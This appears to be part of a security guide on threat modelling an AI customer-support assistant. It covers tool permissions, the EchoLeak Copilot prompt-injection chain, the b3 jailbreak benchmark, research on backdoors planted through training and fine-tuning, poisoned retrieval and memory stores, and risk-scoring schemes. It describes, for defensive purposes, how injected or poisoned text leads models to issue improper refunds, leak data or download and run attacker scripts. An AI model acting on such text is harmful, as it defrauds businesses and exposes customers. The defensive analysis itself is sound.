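| Functions | The model supplies any order number and amount | A refund on the order under discussion, for an amount taken from the order record | The model supplies any recipient and text | A reply to the customer in this conversation |
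| Permissions | The key can refund any order in full | A key that the payment service itself caps at $200 | The key can send to any address from the support account | A key that works only for replies to open conversations |
| Autonomy | Refunds up to $200 need no approval, and their number has no limit | Automatic payment only if code confirms that the order qualifies, with a limit on repeated refunds | No person reads the e-mails before they go out | Automatic sending for ordinary replies; approval for anything unusual, such as a promise of compensation |

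The $200 limit protects less than it appears to, because the key doesn't enforce it and it applies to each refund separately. A customer with ten old orders could get $2,000 in refunds without any of them needing approval.

The e-mail tool has to rely mostly on narrow functions and permissions because employees couldn't read tens of thousands of replies a day before they went out. Fixing the recipient in code, for example, would stop T6 without anyone having to read the replies.

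The lookup tool needs an audit too, since T2 depends on it. OWASP's list of excessive permissions includes almost the same fault, where a tool acts for one user but connects through an account that can read everybody's files. *LLM agents security duality* adds that permissions lasting longer than the task increase the risk, so the team should also note when each key expires.

OWASP counts a model's mistakes, as well as injection, among the causes of harm, so the audit also helps with T5, the misstated returns policy. If code checks the order date, it will refuse a refund on day 60 whether the customer lied or the model got the policy wrong. The retailer would still have to deal with a customer who was promised 90 days for returns by its assistant.

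### A quick design test

Willison's test is faster than a full audit. A reviewer checks whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs the untrusted content to deliver instructions, the private data to have something worth stealing, and the way out to collect it.

Meta credits Willison's test as an inspiration for its Rule of Two, which the retailer's intake form already uses. The main difference is that Meta's third property also includes changing state, such as altering a record or spending money. This matters for T1 because the attacker gets a refund without stealing any data. A team using only Willison's test could block every route for data to leave the system and still pay the refund.

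Meta illustrates its rule with an imaginary e-mail assistant, Email-Bot. Removing any one of the bot's properties stops an attacker from stealing the user's e-mail. The same options exist for the support assistant, but none is attractive.

| Property to remove | Email-Bot | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read messages only from trusted senders | Not possible, because it exists to answer customers |
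| Private data and sensitive systems | Run without access to sensitive data | Answer general questions from help articles only |
| Outward effects | Write only to trusted recipients, or send after a person approves | Draft replies and refunds for an employee to approve |

Meta requires human approval "or another reliable means of validation" for an agent that needs all three properties in one session. The retailer might argue that its code counts as validation if it checks every refund and fixes the recipient of every e-mail. That seems reasonable for those two actions, but Meta doesn't define "reliable", so the team should record why it thinks the code qualifies.

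Both tests can give a wrong answer if the team overlooks a way for data to leave the system, such as the links and pictures that the intake form asks about. Even when the answer is correct, the tests don't cover several threats, including mistakes such as T5. T3, the scammer's phone number in a help article, needs no access to private data because customers hand over their card details themselves. Meta classes misinformation in a reply as a lower-consequence outcome, but these customers could lose more than the retailer would lose to T1.

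The tests also don't measure how much damage an agent could do. An agent that can issue a $5 voucher gets the same result as one that can empty a bank account. The tests are useful for finding designs that need a closer look, which is how the intake form uses Meta's rule, but a design that passes still needs a threat model.

### The boundaries that EchoLeak crossed

The Copilot flaw that Schneider discusses is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft completed the fix in May, and the researchers published their report in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. People call it a "zero-click" flaw because ordinary use of Copilot was enough to trigger it, without the victim clicking on anything in the attacker's e-mail.

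Copilot can draw on a user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how an attack on Copilot got past several defences in turn. The attack crossed trust boundaries four times.

| Boundary | Protection | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender to the user's mailbox | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The classifier didn't recognise them |
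| Mailbox to the model's context | Copilot retrieves only what the user may read | The user may read the e-mail, so it entered the same context as private files |
| Model's output to the displayed reply | Filters that remove outside links and pictures | The filters missed some forms of them |
| User's browser to the internet | A list of sites that the browser may contact | A Microsoft service on the list relayed the request |

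The crossing into the context is the most instructive because the permission check worked. The user was allowed to read both the e-mail and the private files, so a reviewer who tested only whether Copilot showed people files they weren't allowed to see would have found nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" should not "be able to relate to privileged data".

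The last crossing involved a second confused deputy. The browser trusted a Microsoft service, which relayed a request for the attacker.

Even the official record is unclear about the boundary. The entry for EchoLeak in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes two severity assessments. Microsoft marks the flaw's scope as "changed", meaning that the damage reaches beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component, while NIST marks it "unchanged". The entry also lists EchoLeak under a general category for injection flaws, whose name refers to failing to neutralise "special elements". That term fits the quotation mark in an SQL attack, but an instruction to a language model can consist entirely of ordinary words.

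EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack could work against a widely used product, although in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. He reports that suppliers usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave, which fits the advice to assume that the model will fail.

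The retailer's approval screen for large refunds has a similar but less obvious weakness if it loads pictures from web addresses in the model's summary. A customer's e-mail could then cause an employee's browser to send order data to an outsider, so the screen should display the summary as plain text.

### Stating a threat as a snapshot

Two people testing T1 could use different orders and different versions of the prompt, then disagree about whether the attack worked. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise format called a threat snapshot. The team came mainly from Lakera, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute.

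A snapshot captures one call to the model at the moment of attack. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the context for that call contains everything the model needs to produce its answer. A snapshot of T1 would look like this:

| Part of the snapshot | T1 |
|---|---|
| Agent | Support assistant with lookup, refund and e-mail tools |
| State | A customer has written about a kettle bought 60 days ago, and the service has fetched her order |
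| Context | The full system prompt, tool descriptions, returns policy, order record and e-mail |
| Type of attack | Direct, because the attacker is the user; the aim is to make the model use a tool with improper inputs |
| Insertion | The attack text goes into the body of the e-mail |
| Score | 1 if the model requests a refund on this order, otherwise 0 |

Bazinska and colleagues suggest finding more threats by listing the ways attack text can arrive and the objectives an attacker might have, then writing a snapshot for each pair that makes sense. They group the objectives into six types: stealing data, inserting content, manipulating decisions, denying service, compromising tools and bypassing content rules.

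A snapshot tests the model rather than the whole product. If T1 scores 1 but the service refuses the refund, the retailer loses nothing. The team should record both results, since the refund check may be the only thing preventing the payment.

T2 needs two snapshots, one for looking up the stranger's order and another for putting it in a reply. For such chains, Bazinska and colleagues propose using the lowest score as a lower bound on the overall risk, since an attacker may have other routes. But the lowest score can be too high for this one route. If the lookup works in 50% of attempts, the reply works in 40%, and the two are independent, both work in only 20% of attempts.

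### What the b3 benchmark found

Bazinska and colleagues used snapshots to build the b3 benchmark, which compares how well different models resist attack. Its 30 snapshots cover ten imaginary agents, including a travel planner, a legal assistant and a shopping assistant, each with three levels of defence: a basic system prompt, a stronger prompt with more harmless text around it where relevant, and the basic prompt plus a check in which the same model judges the output.

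The attacks came from a game in which 947 people tried to fool the agents, each playing against one of seven models. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers ran the successful attacks again on all seven models and kept the seven best for each agent and level, or 210 attacks. They then tested 34 models by running each agent's 21 attacks five times on every snapshot of that agent, which gave 3,150 results per model in one setting.

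Each result gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the attack achieved its aim. The vulnerability score is the average of these results over the five runs, then over the attacks, then over the snapshots, and lower is better. It isn't the chance that a typical attack will work, because the researchers chose the strongest attacks and some results earn partial credit.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, both with reasoning switched on, meaning that they generated intermediate text before answering. In a separate table of 19 models with reasoning, which excludes the Claude 4.5 models, scores ranged from 0.20 for Grok 4 to 0.59 for Qwen3-32B.

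Reasoning improved most models' scores, although two very small models got worse. Bazinska and colleagues note that this contradicts an earlier study. Without reasoning, larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models were generally safer, but the two most capable ranked only eighth and fourteenth. Models available only as a service mostly scored better than downloadable ones, though the comparison is uneven because providers often add filters.

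The ranking also changed with the type of attack. A model that resists requests to reveal its instructions may be worse at resisting attempts to trigger improper tool calls, so the retailer should give more weight to the tool-call results than to the overall rank.

Bazinska and colleagues checked whether different scenarios would change the ranking. They built ten alternative snapshots and used a language model to adapt the attacks. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 would be a perfect match. They report that this is higher than the correlation for about 97% of random rankings. With 34 models, it would be higher than for almost every random ranking, so the check probably covered far fewer models, perhaps only the seven from the game. The result modestly supports their claim that the ten agents are representative.

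The retailer shouldn't choose a model from this ranking now, because the newest models in it date from November 2025 and providers have released several more since. Running the public version of the benchmark on a current model would help, but the result could look too reassuring because the researchers withheld the strongest attacks to prevent misuse. The public attacks average a score of 0.18 across the models, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the full benchmark.

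The retailer also needs snapshots of its own, because none of the benchmark's ten agents faces an attack that tries to obtain a refund the customer isn't owed. The shopping assistant can arrange refunds, but the attack on it only tries to reveal the list of tools. The attack on the company messaging assistant is close to T6, since the attacker tries to send every employee an e-mail in the chief executive's name.

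## Data poisoning in the threat model

T3 (the altered help article) and T4 (the planted behaviour) both begin before the customer writes. Somebody has already changed what the assistant reads or what the model learned, so the e-mail that triggers the harm can look ordinary. An altered article may also contain instructions to the model, which makes it indirect injection, but a false phone number is enough for T3.

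### Four points of entry

Bad data can reach the support assistant at four points, and different people control each one. A finding headed only "data poisoning" would leave an engineer unsure which data to protect.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts | How anyone would notice | What the product team can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's original training | Anyone whose web pages or comments the supplier collects | Until the supplier retrains or retires the model | Probably only if someone happens to use the trigger | The choice of model and what it is allowed to do |
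| Fine-tuning | People who prepare the examples, and customers if the examples include their messages | Until the team retrains from a clean copy | A review of the examples, or a test that includes the trigger | The examples, and whether to fine-tune at all |
| Retrieval store | 40 employees and several manufacturers | Until someone corrects the article and rebuilds the index | Complaints, or a comparison with the approved text | Permissions, approval and rollback |
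| Memory | The customer, and anyone whose text the model reads during the conversation | Until the entry expires or someone deletes it | A reply that relies on something the retailer never agreed | What the service saves, and for how long |

The retailer doesn't fine-tune, so the second row applies only if its plans change.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

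The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Every size had runs with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

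A poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

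The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

The team also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

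Souly and colleagues acknowledge two large gaps. They didn't give the models poisoned from scratch the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might have removed the planted behaviour. They also tested only simple behaviours. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Shostack is less careful in his PHANTOM-B paper, where he describes poisoning as "when this phrase appears, do this" and says it takes roughly 250 documents. The experiment supports that number for making a model produce gibberish, but not for T4, in which the model has to request a refund.

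### From gibberish to actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled part of the first gap and tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model again.

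One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a victim's own request might include. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule as if it were fact, in ordinary prose such as a note about a software change.

With that kind of document and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the chance in a single conversation would be lower. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning, since poisoned and clean models of the largest size averaged 58.5% and 58.3%.

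These results took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. When the team cut the number to 2,500, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20.0%. Training a model to take an action therefore seems to need much more poison than training it to produce gibberish, but each figure comes from a single run, and the team doesn't report testing the file-path trigger with fewer documents. Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

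An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this could be done through comments on public web pages. A scan of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, an archive that many developers train on, found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one openly published training pipeline. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of pages.

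At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 comments in the training data, and nearly 400 million to plant 500,000. Even the first figure may be too low for an attack like the one Souly and colleagues tested, because their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the simulated comments averaged about 38 words.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one brand over a rival. In the largest model (1.3 billion parameters), the poisoned data raised the preference for that brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models lost more of the effect in this study but kept more of it in Hu and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that clean training data often touches on general preferences but rarely includes a specific trigger, so it does little to change the model's response to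 that trigger.

### Fine-tuning on customers' messages

If the retailer fine-tuned a model on old support conversations, its customers would have written some of the training data. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

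A team therefore needs to take the risk seriously even if only a tiny share of its examples came from strangers. It needs to know where each batch came from, have someone review the customer-written text, and keep the original model so it can start again.

### Poisoned retrieval stores

*DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documents and material imported from third parties among the private sources an attacker might alter. It also cites earlier work in which a single poisoned document was enough to produce a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The search has to select the document first, and how often it does so varies widely.

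In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), the system retrieved the attackers' planted material in 38% of 50 tests on a collection of computer security questions. The rate fell to zero when the system combined search by meaning with ordinary keyword search, but attacks redesigned for the combined search succeeded in 20% to 44% of cases. On a collection of Wikipedia text, every attack reached the search results but none was stealthy. A success rate from one collection is therefore weak evidence of how well attacks would work on the retailer's help articles.

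Laboratory figures can also be too high. *Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks work only on documents short enough to escape preprocessing, because practical systems split longer ones into chunks before indexing them. These obstacles hardly affect T3, because the attacker edits the genuine returns article, which the search already selects, and a phone number easily fits in one chunk.

Some defences filter documents after the search has found them. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. It found that defences could prevent some attacks but could also introduce the attacker's chosen answer where it had not appeared before. A team that tries such a filter should also run it on clean documents and count the mistakes it introduces.

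*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that a simpler defence worked best. The system excluded any document whose hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, was missing from an approved list. This blocked poisoned passages but didn't filter the descriptions of people, things and relationships that the system had built from the documents. In 14 of 16 measurable cases, wording from an excluded document still reached the prompt through those descriptions. The approved list also can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, so someone has to judge a document's content before adding it to the list.

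### Memory that carries over

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures separately how often an attack writes a malicious entry to memory and how often that entry affects a later session. A team needs both figures. In one setting tested in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an agent stored about 99% of the poisoned entries but hardly ever acted on them, because it retrieved only three memories at a time and these were mostly legitimate. Attacks succeeded more often when it retrieved ten.

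*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole attack on six current models. A user asked an assistant to read a document containing hidden text designed to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The researchers then checked whether the memory influenced a later, separate conversation. The table gives the range across the models when each saved its own memories.

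| Stage | False preferences and beliefs | False instructions about actions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant saves the memory | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| System retrieves it for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Assistant acts on it once retrieved | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Whole chain, related request | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Whole chain, unrelated request | 0–1.0% | 0–5.0% |

Every model did better when a separate program decided what to save, a setup closer to the retailer's automatic summaries, but up to 86.4% of the false preferences were still saved. Instructions not to save memories from outside text nearly eliminated the problem for some models, but not all. For Kimi-K2.6, the best-worded instructions reduced the share of false preferences saved to 6.2%, but an attack rewritten to get around them raised it to 64.6%.

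Because the retailer saves each summary under one account, the customer who claimed "free returns for life" corrupts only her own record, although she may profit from it. A help article with a false phone number could do more damage, because the number might end up in hundreds of customers' summaries and stay there after an employee corrects the article. *MemPoison* (2026) gives some support for this concern. Across ten agents, text that arrived through tools or other agents corrupted memory more often than text from users.

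*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that users and auditors be able to see what a system has stored, why, when it expires and how to delete it. The retailer could save only the order number, the problem and the outcome, each with its source, and delete them after 90 days. The service never needs to store the returns policy in its memory of a customer, because it can fetch the current version.

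### The reviews that already exist

Companies can cover each of the four entry points by adding a question to a review that most of them already run.

| Entry point | Existing review | Question to add |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's original training | Supplier assessment | What did the supplier train on, how does it screen that text, and how will it announce a new version? |
| Fine-tuning | Software supply-chain checks and change approval | Where did the base model and each batch of examples come from, and who approved them? |
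| Retrieval store | Access control on content systems | Who can publish an article, and who has to approve it? |
| Memory | Design review and change approval | What may the service save, under whose account, and for how long? |

The question about articles is easy to miss because access reviews often concentrate on who can read confidential material, and help articles are public. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes control over both read and write access as the first line of defence for these systems.

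### What a signature or bill of materials proves

A digital signature on a model file proves that the file hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. A team that checks the signature after downloading a model can tell if someone swapped the file on the way.

A bill of materials lists what went into the model, such as the base model, the datasets and the software libraries. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, a company can use the list to find the affected products. The list's accuracy depends on the people who compiled it, and a signature proves who issued the list but doesn't prove that it is complete.

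A valid signature and an accurate bill of materials don't show that a model's training data was clean. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned could have had both, because the poison was in the training text before there was a finished model to sign. An attestation, a signed record of how someone produced a file, has a similar limit. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites work in which checks on the origin of retrieved documents failed to stop an insider with a valid key.

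The check should also cover every file the team downloads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model's chat template, which arranges the conversation before the model reads it. The researchers tested 18 models and say their tool can alter a model file in under a minute. A team that verified only the model's weights (its trained parameters) could miss the change.

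The retailer never receives a model file and has no signature to check. Even if its code names a fixed version, the retailer has to trust the provider to run that version.

### T3: a fix inside the company

Suppose a thief with one employee's login changes the returns number on a Friday evening, and the assistant gives out that number in 300 conversations a day. By Monday evening, about 900 customers would have it. (These figures are illustrative.)

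The retailer can fix most of this without changing the model. All 40 employees could still write drafts, but only four could publish them. Changes to phone numbers, payment details or refund terms would need a second person's approval, and manufacturers' text would arrive as a draft. The index would contain only approved versions. A thief would then need two logins or an inattentive approver. Urgent corrections would take longer, so there is good reason to require the second approval only for the riskiest details.

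Ordinary code can catch some of what approvers miss. The retailer could keep its official phone numbers in a separate record and have the service hold back any reply that gives a different number for the retailer. This check would be easy to test, though it wouldn't catch a false returns period.

The team also needs a way to undo the damage. The conversation logs would show which customers received the false number, so the retailer could warn them. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) also relies on a record of the chunk boundaries to trace a bad answer to its source. The retailer would then have to restore the article, rebuild the index and delete the number from any saved summaries.

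### T4: supplier, tests and limits on effects

The retailer can't fix T4 at its source. T4 is also further than the other threats from anything researchers have demonstrated. The behaviour in Hu and colleagues' study was a fixed command, and they say they haven't shown that commands which adapt to the situation would last as well. A refund request has to include the right order number and use a tool that outsiders may not know about. An attacker might get around this by publishing documents that state as fact that customers who quote a certain code are owed a refund, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that.

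The retailer can prefer a supplier that explains how it screens training data, tests for hidden triggers and gives notice of new versions. The retailer can't verify most of these explanations, but a supplier that refuses to discuss the subject is a worse choice. Code that can easily switch to another model also helps, since switching may be the only quick remedy if someone discovers a trigger. Who is responsible for such supplier-side findings needs to be agreed separately.

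Testing has limited value against a secret phrase, because no tester can try every possible phrase. An attacker who wanted the behaviour to appear without further effort might instead choose words that occur naturally in the retailer's e-mails, such as a brand name. The file-path trigger worked this way, even with paths that weren't in the poisoned documents. The team should therefore run realistic refund requests containing the retailer's own product and brand names, repeat each one many times, and add them to its tests for new model versions. A clean result would make a naturally occurring trigger less likely but would not be evidence against a secret phrase.

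Limits on what a poisoned model can do are more dependable because they work even if nobody knows the trigger. Hu and colleagues also consider checks on an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. The refund check that stops the payments in T1 and T5 works here too, so the team can link all three findings to one piece of engineering work. The team would still need to consider what a poisoned model might write in an e-mail, which the refund check doesn't cover.

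## Rating AI findings

The review found six threats to the support assistant, and the retailer's three security engineers can't work on all of them at once. They rate the threats to decide where to start, and in many companies the rating also determines who has to approve the release. Teams usually multiply impact by likelihood, calculate a score with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), or look the flaw up in a severity table. Each method can mislead when the same input produces different results on different runs.

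### Impact times likelihood

Teams that multiply impact by likelihood typically score each from 1 to 5 and rank the findings by the product. Newer schemes often start from this method. *CORTEX* (2025), an academic risk score for AI systems, begins with a version of likelihood times impact, then adjusts it for regulation, technical exposure and where the system runs.

A catastrophe rated 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood gets the same total as a trivial nuisance that happens constantly. With a model, "likelihood" is also ambiguous. It could mean the chance of harm in one conversation, in a year, or when somebody is deliberately trying to cause it.

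Suppose the assistant makes a harmful error once in a million conversations. Most people would give that a 1. But the assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day:

50,000 × 365 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 18 errors a year

That is about one every 20 days. Eighteen badly worded greetings would hardly matter, but sending eighteen customers' home addresses to strangers would. The team is also unlikely to see such a rare error in testing before launch.

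Low rates are even less reassuring when someone is trying to cause the failure. If an injection works 0.5% of the time, each try fails with probability 0.995. For 200 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

An attacker could send 200 e-mails in an afternoon, and they would make up only 0.4% of the day's conversations.

### Attackers who adapt

The 63% assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but real attackers learn from the assistant's replies. If the assistant refuses a refund because the order is too old, the attacker's next e-mail can include an excuse for the delay. Suppose an attacker learns enough from the first 50 tries to raise the success rate from 0.5% to 5% for the next 50. The chance of at least one success in the 100 tries is then about 94%, compared with 39% at a constant 0.5%.

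Independence can also fail in the other direction. The 0.5% might be an average over 200 different texts, one of which always works while the others never do. Resending one that never works would achieve nothing, but an attacker who found the one that works could keep using it.

The retailer can also react, for example by blocking an account after several suspicious e-mails. The calculation therefore shows that a low success rate offers little protection against a persistent attacker, but it can't predict when a particular attacker will succeed.

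### Microsoft's proposal to put impact first

In its 2026 guidance on AI risk, Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for systems used on a massive scale. An event that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day worldwide, yet a low likelihood score creates "false comfort" and pressure to dismiss the risk.

Microsoft wants teams to prioritize threats by impact and use likelihood to shape the response. For a rare but severe failure, teams may rely on staff who can step in and review what happened, while a frequent one needs automatic controls. Every threat needs a response plan, however unlikely it is.

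The problem in the example is more with how teams measure likelihood than with multiplication. A team that multiplied the harm from one error by 18 errors a year would get a sensible estimate of the annual harm. The result is falsely reassuring when the team uses the chance of an error per conversation, or a score based on it. Still, Microsoft's approach has an advantage when nobody knows the real rate, because a team under pressure to ship can guess low.

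The approach works poorly when many findings share the top impact level. Suppose the retailer assigns that level to any threat to customers' privacy or money. T2 (the leaked order), T3 (the altered help article) and T6 (scam e-mails from the support address) would all qualify, and the engineers would still have to decide which to put first. Putting T2 ahead of T3 makes sense because any customer could attempt T2, but that is a judgement about likelihood.

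Microsoft also doesn't specify whether impact means the harm from one event or the total. If T5, the misstated returns policy, caused five wrong refunds a day at an average of $100, it would cost the retailer about $182,500 a year. A team that rated the harm from a single wrong refund would put T5 near the bottom of the list.

### CVSS and its limits

CVSS gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether another person has to take part. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, in both the vulnerable system and any systems beyond it.

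A CVSS score is a poor guide to what a company should fix first, even for ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that the score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw, whether the affected system is exposed and how much the business depends on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that a directive moves US federal agencies away from ranking flaws by CVSS severity. The directive dates from June 2026, and CISA has urged other organisations to adopt similar policies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

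A companion system called EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It covers only vulnerabilities on the public CVE list, so it does not score a weakness in one retailer's private assistant.

CVSS also has no field for how often an attack on a model succeeds. Attack complexity is either low or high, so an injection that works once in 200 tries could get the same score as one that works half the time. Assessors may disagree about where the vulnerable system ends, as Microsoft and NIST did over EchoLeak. CVSS rates vulnerabilities, so a team has no obvious way to score T5 with it.

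### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version, 0.8, to 19 March. The formula has two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

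The factor sum is the total of ten marks, each 0, 0.5 or 1. OWASP gives marks for autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, variable behaviour, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, work with other agents and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

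Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical. A team should record which version of AIVSS it used, because the formula has changed. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* describes an earlier one that averaged the CVSS score with the agent's score.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses a series of prompt injections to shift the goal of a long-running assistant little by little, until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is complex and the direct damage is small. The ten marks add up to 6.5, and OWASP assumes a working demonstration and no mitigation:

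Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 ≈ 7.1

The finding moves from low to high. OWASP takes such a large uplift as a sign that the team should restrict the agent, for instance by reducing its autonomy or tool access, rather than concentrate on the underlying flaw. This is the most useful part of the system, because the ten marks show which features of the agent add most to the score.

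The rating itself is less reliable. OWASP gives the assistant the full mark for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. But under OWASP's rubric, agents get the full mark only if they can alter their tools or control flow, or generate or run code. Those that can change only their own prompts or settings get half a mark, which would give the assistant a medium score of 6.7. OWASP tells users to act on differences that move a score into another band, so this debatable half mark could change what a team does.

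AIVSS also squeezes the scores of findings about the same agent into a narrower range. The draft support assistant would get full marks for autonomy, tools, language, variable behaviour and memory, and half marks for context and opacity, for a total of 6.0. With a working demonstration and no mitigation, a flaw with a CVSS score of zero would still score 5.8, so every finding would score between 5.8 and 10. All ten of OWASP's examples are rated high or critical.

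OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. But the formula adds and multiplies marks whose steps are uneven in the same way. OWASP also asks assessors to consider probability because agents behave unpredictably, but the formula doesn't include a measured success rate. Instead, an agent with more variable behaviour gets a higher score.

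### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a table the company uses to rate reported flaws in its AI products. It builds on earlier work, including Marshall, Parikh and colleagues' guide to rating AI flaws (2019). These are the rows most relevant to the support assistant.

| Flaw | Condition | Severity |
|---|---|---|
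| Prompt injection | The attacker steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, and the user doesn't have to do anything | Critical |
| Prompt injection | The same effects, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
| Prompt injection | The attacker only influences the model's output | Content-related issue |
| Data or model poisoning | The model makes decisions that affect other users, or shows them content | Critical |
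| Data or model poisoning | The effects reach only the attacker | Low |
| Extraction of another user's input | The input is confidential | Important |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Any | Not in scope |

The table suits variable behaviour better than CVSS does, because a reviewer can start from the effect without estimating a success rate. An injection that steals another customer's data is critical whether it works every time or once in 200 tries. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit but gives no scale, so outsiders can't tell how much a low success rate would change the rating.

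### Failures outside security handling

An attack that changes only the content of the model's output counts as a content-related issue. Microsoft assesses such issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI, so the label doesn't mean the harm is minor. Microsoft also leaves out system prompt extraction entirely.

OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications includes both kinds of failure, as misinformation and hidden context exposure. The disagreement over hidden context is smaller than it looks. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders can discover this text and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. A leaked system prompt does little harm if the retailer follows that advice, but if the prompt contains a password, the leak is an ordinary security flaw.

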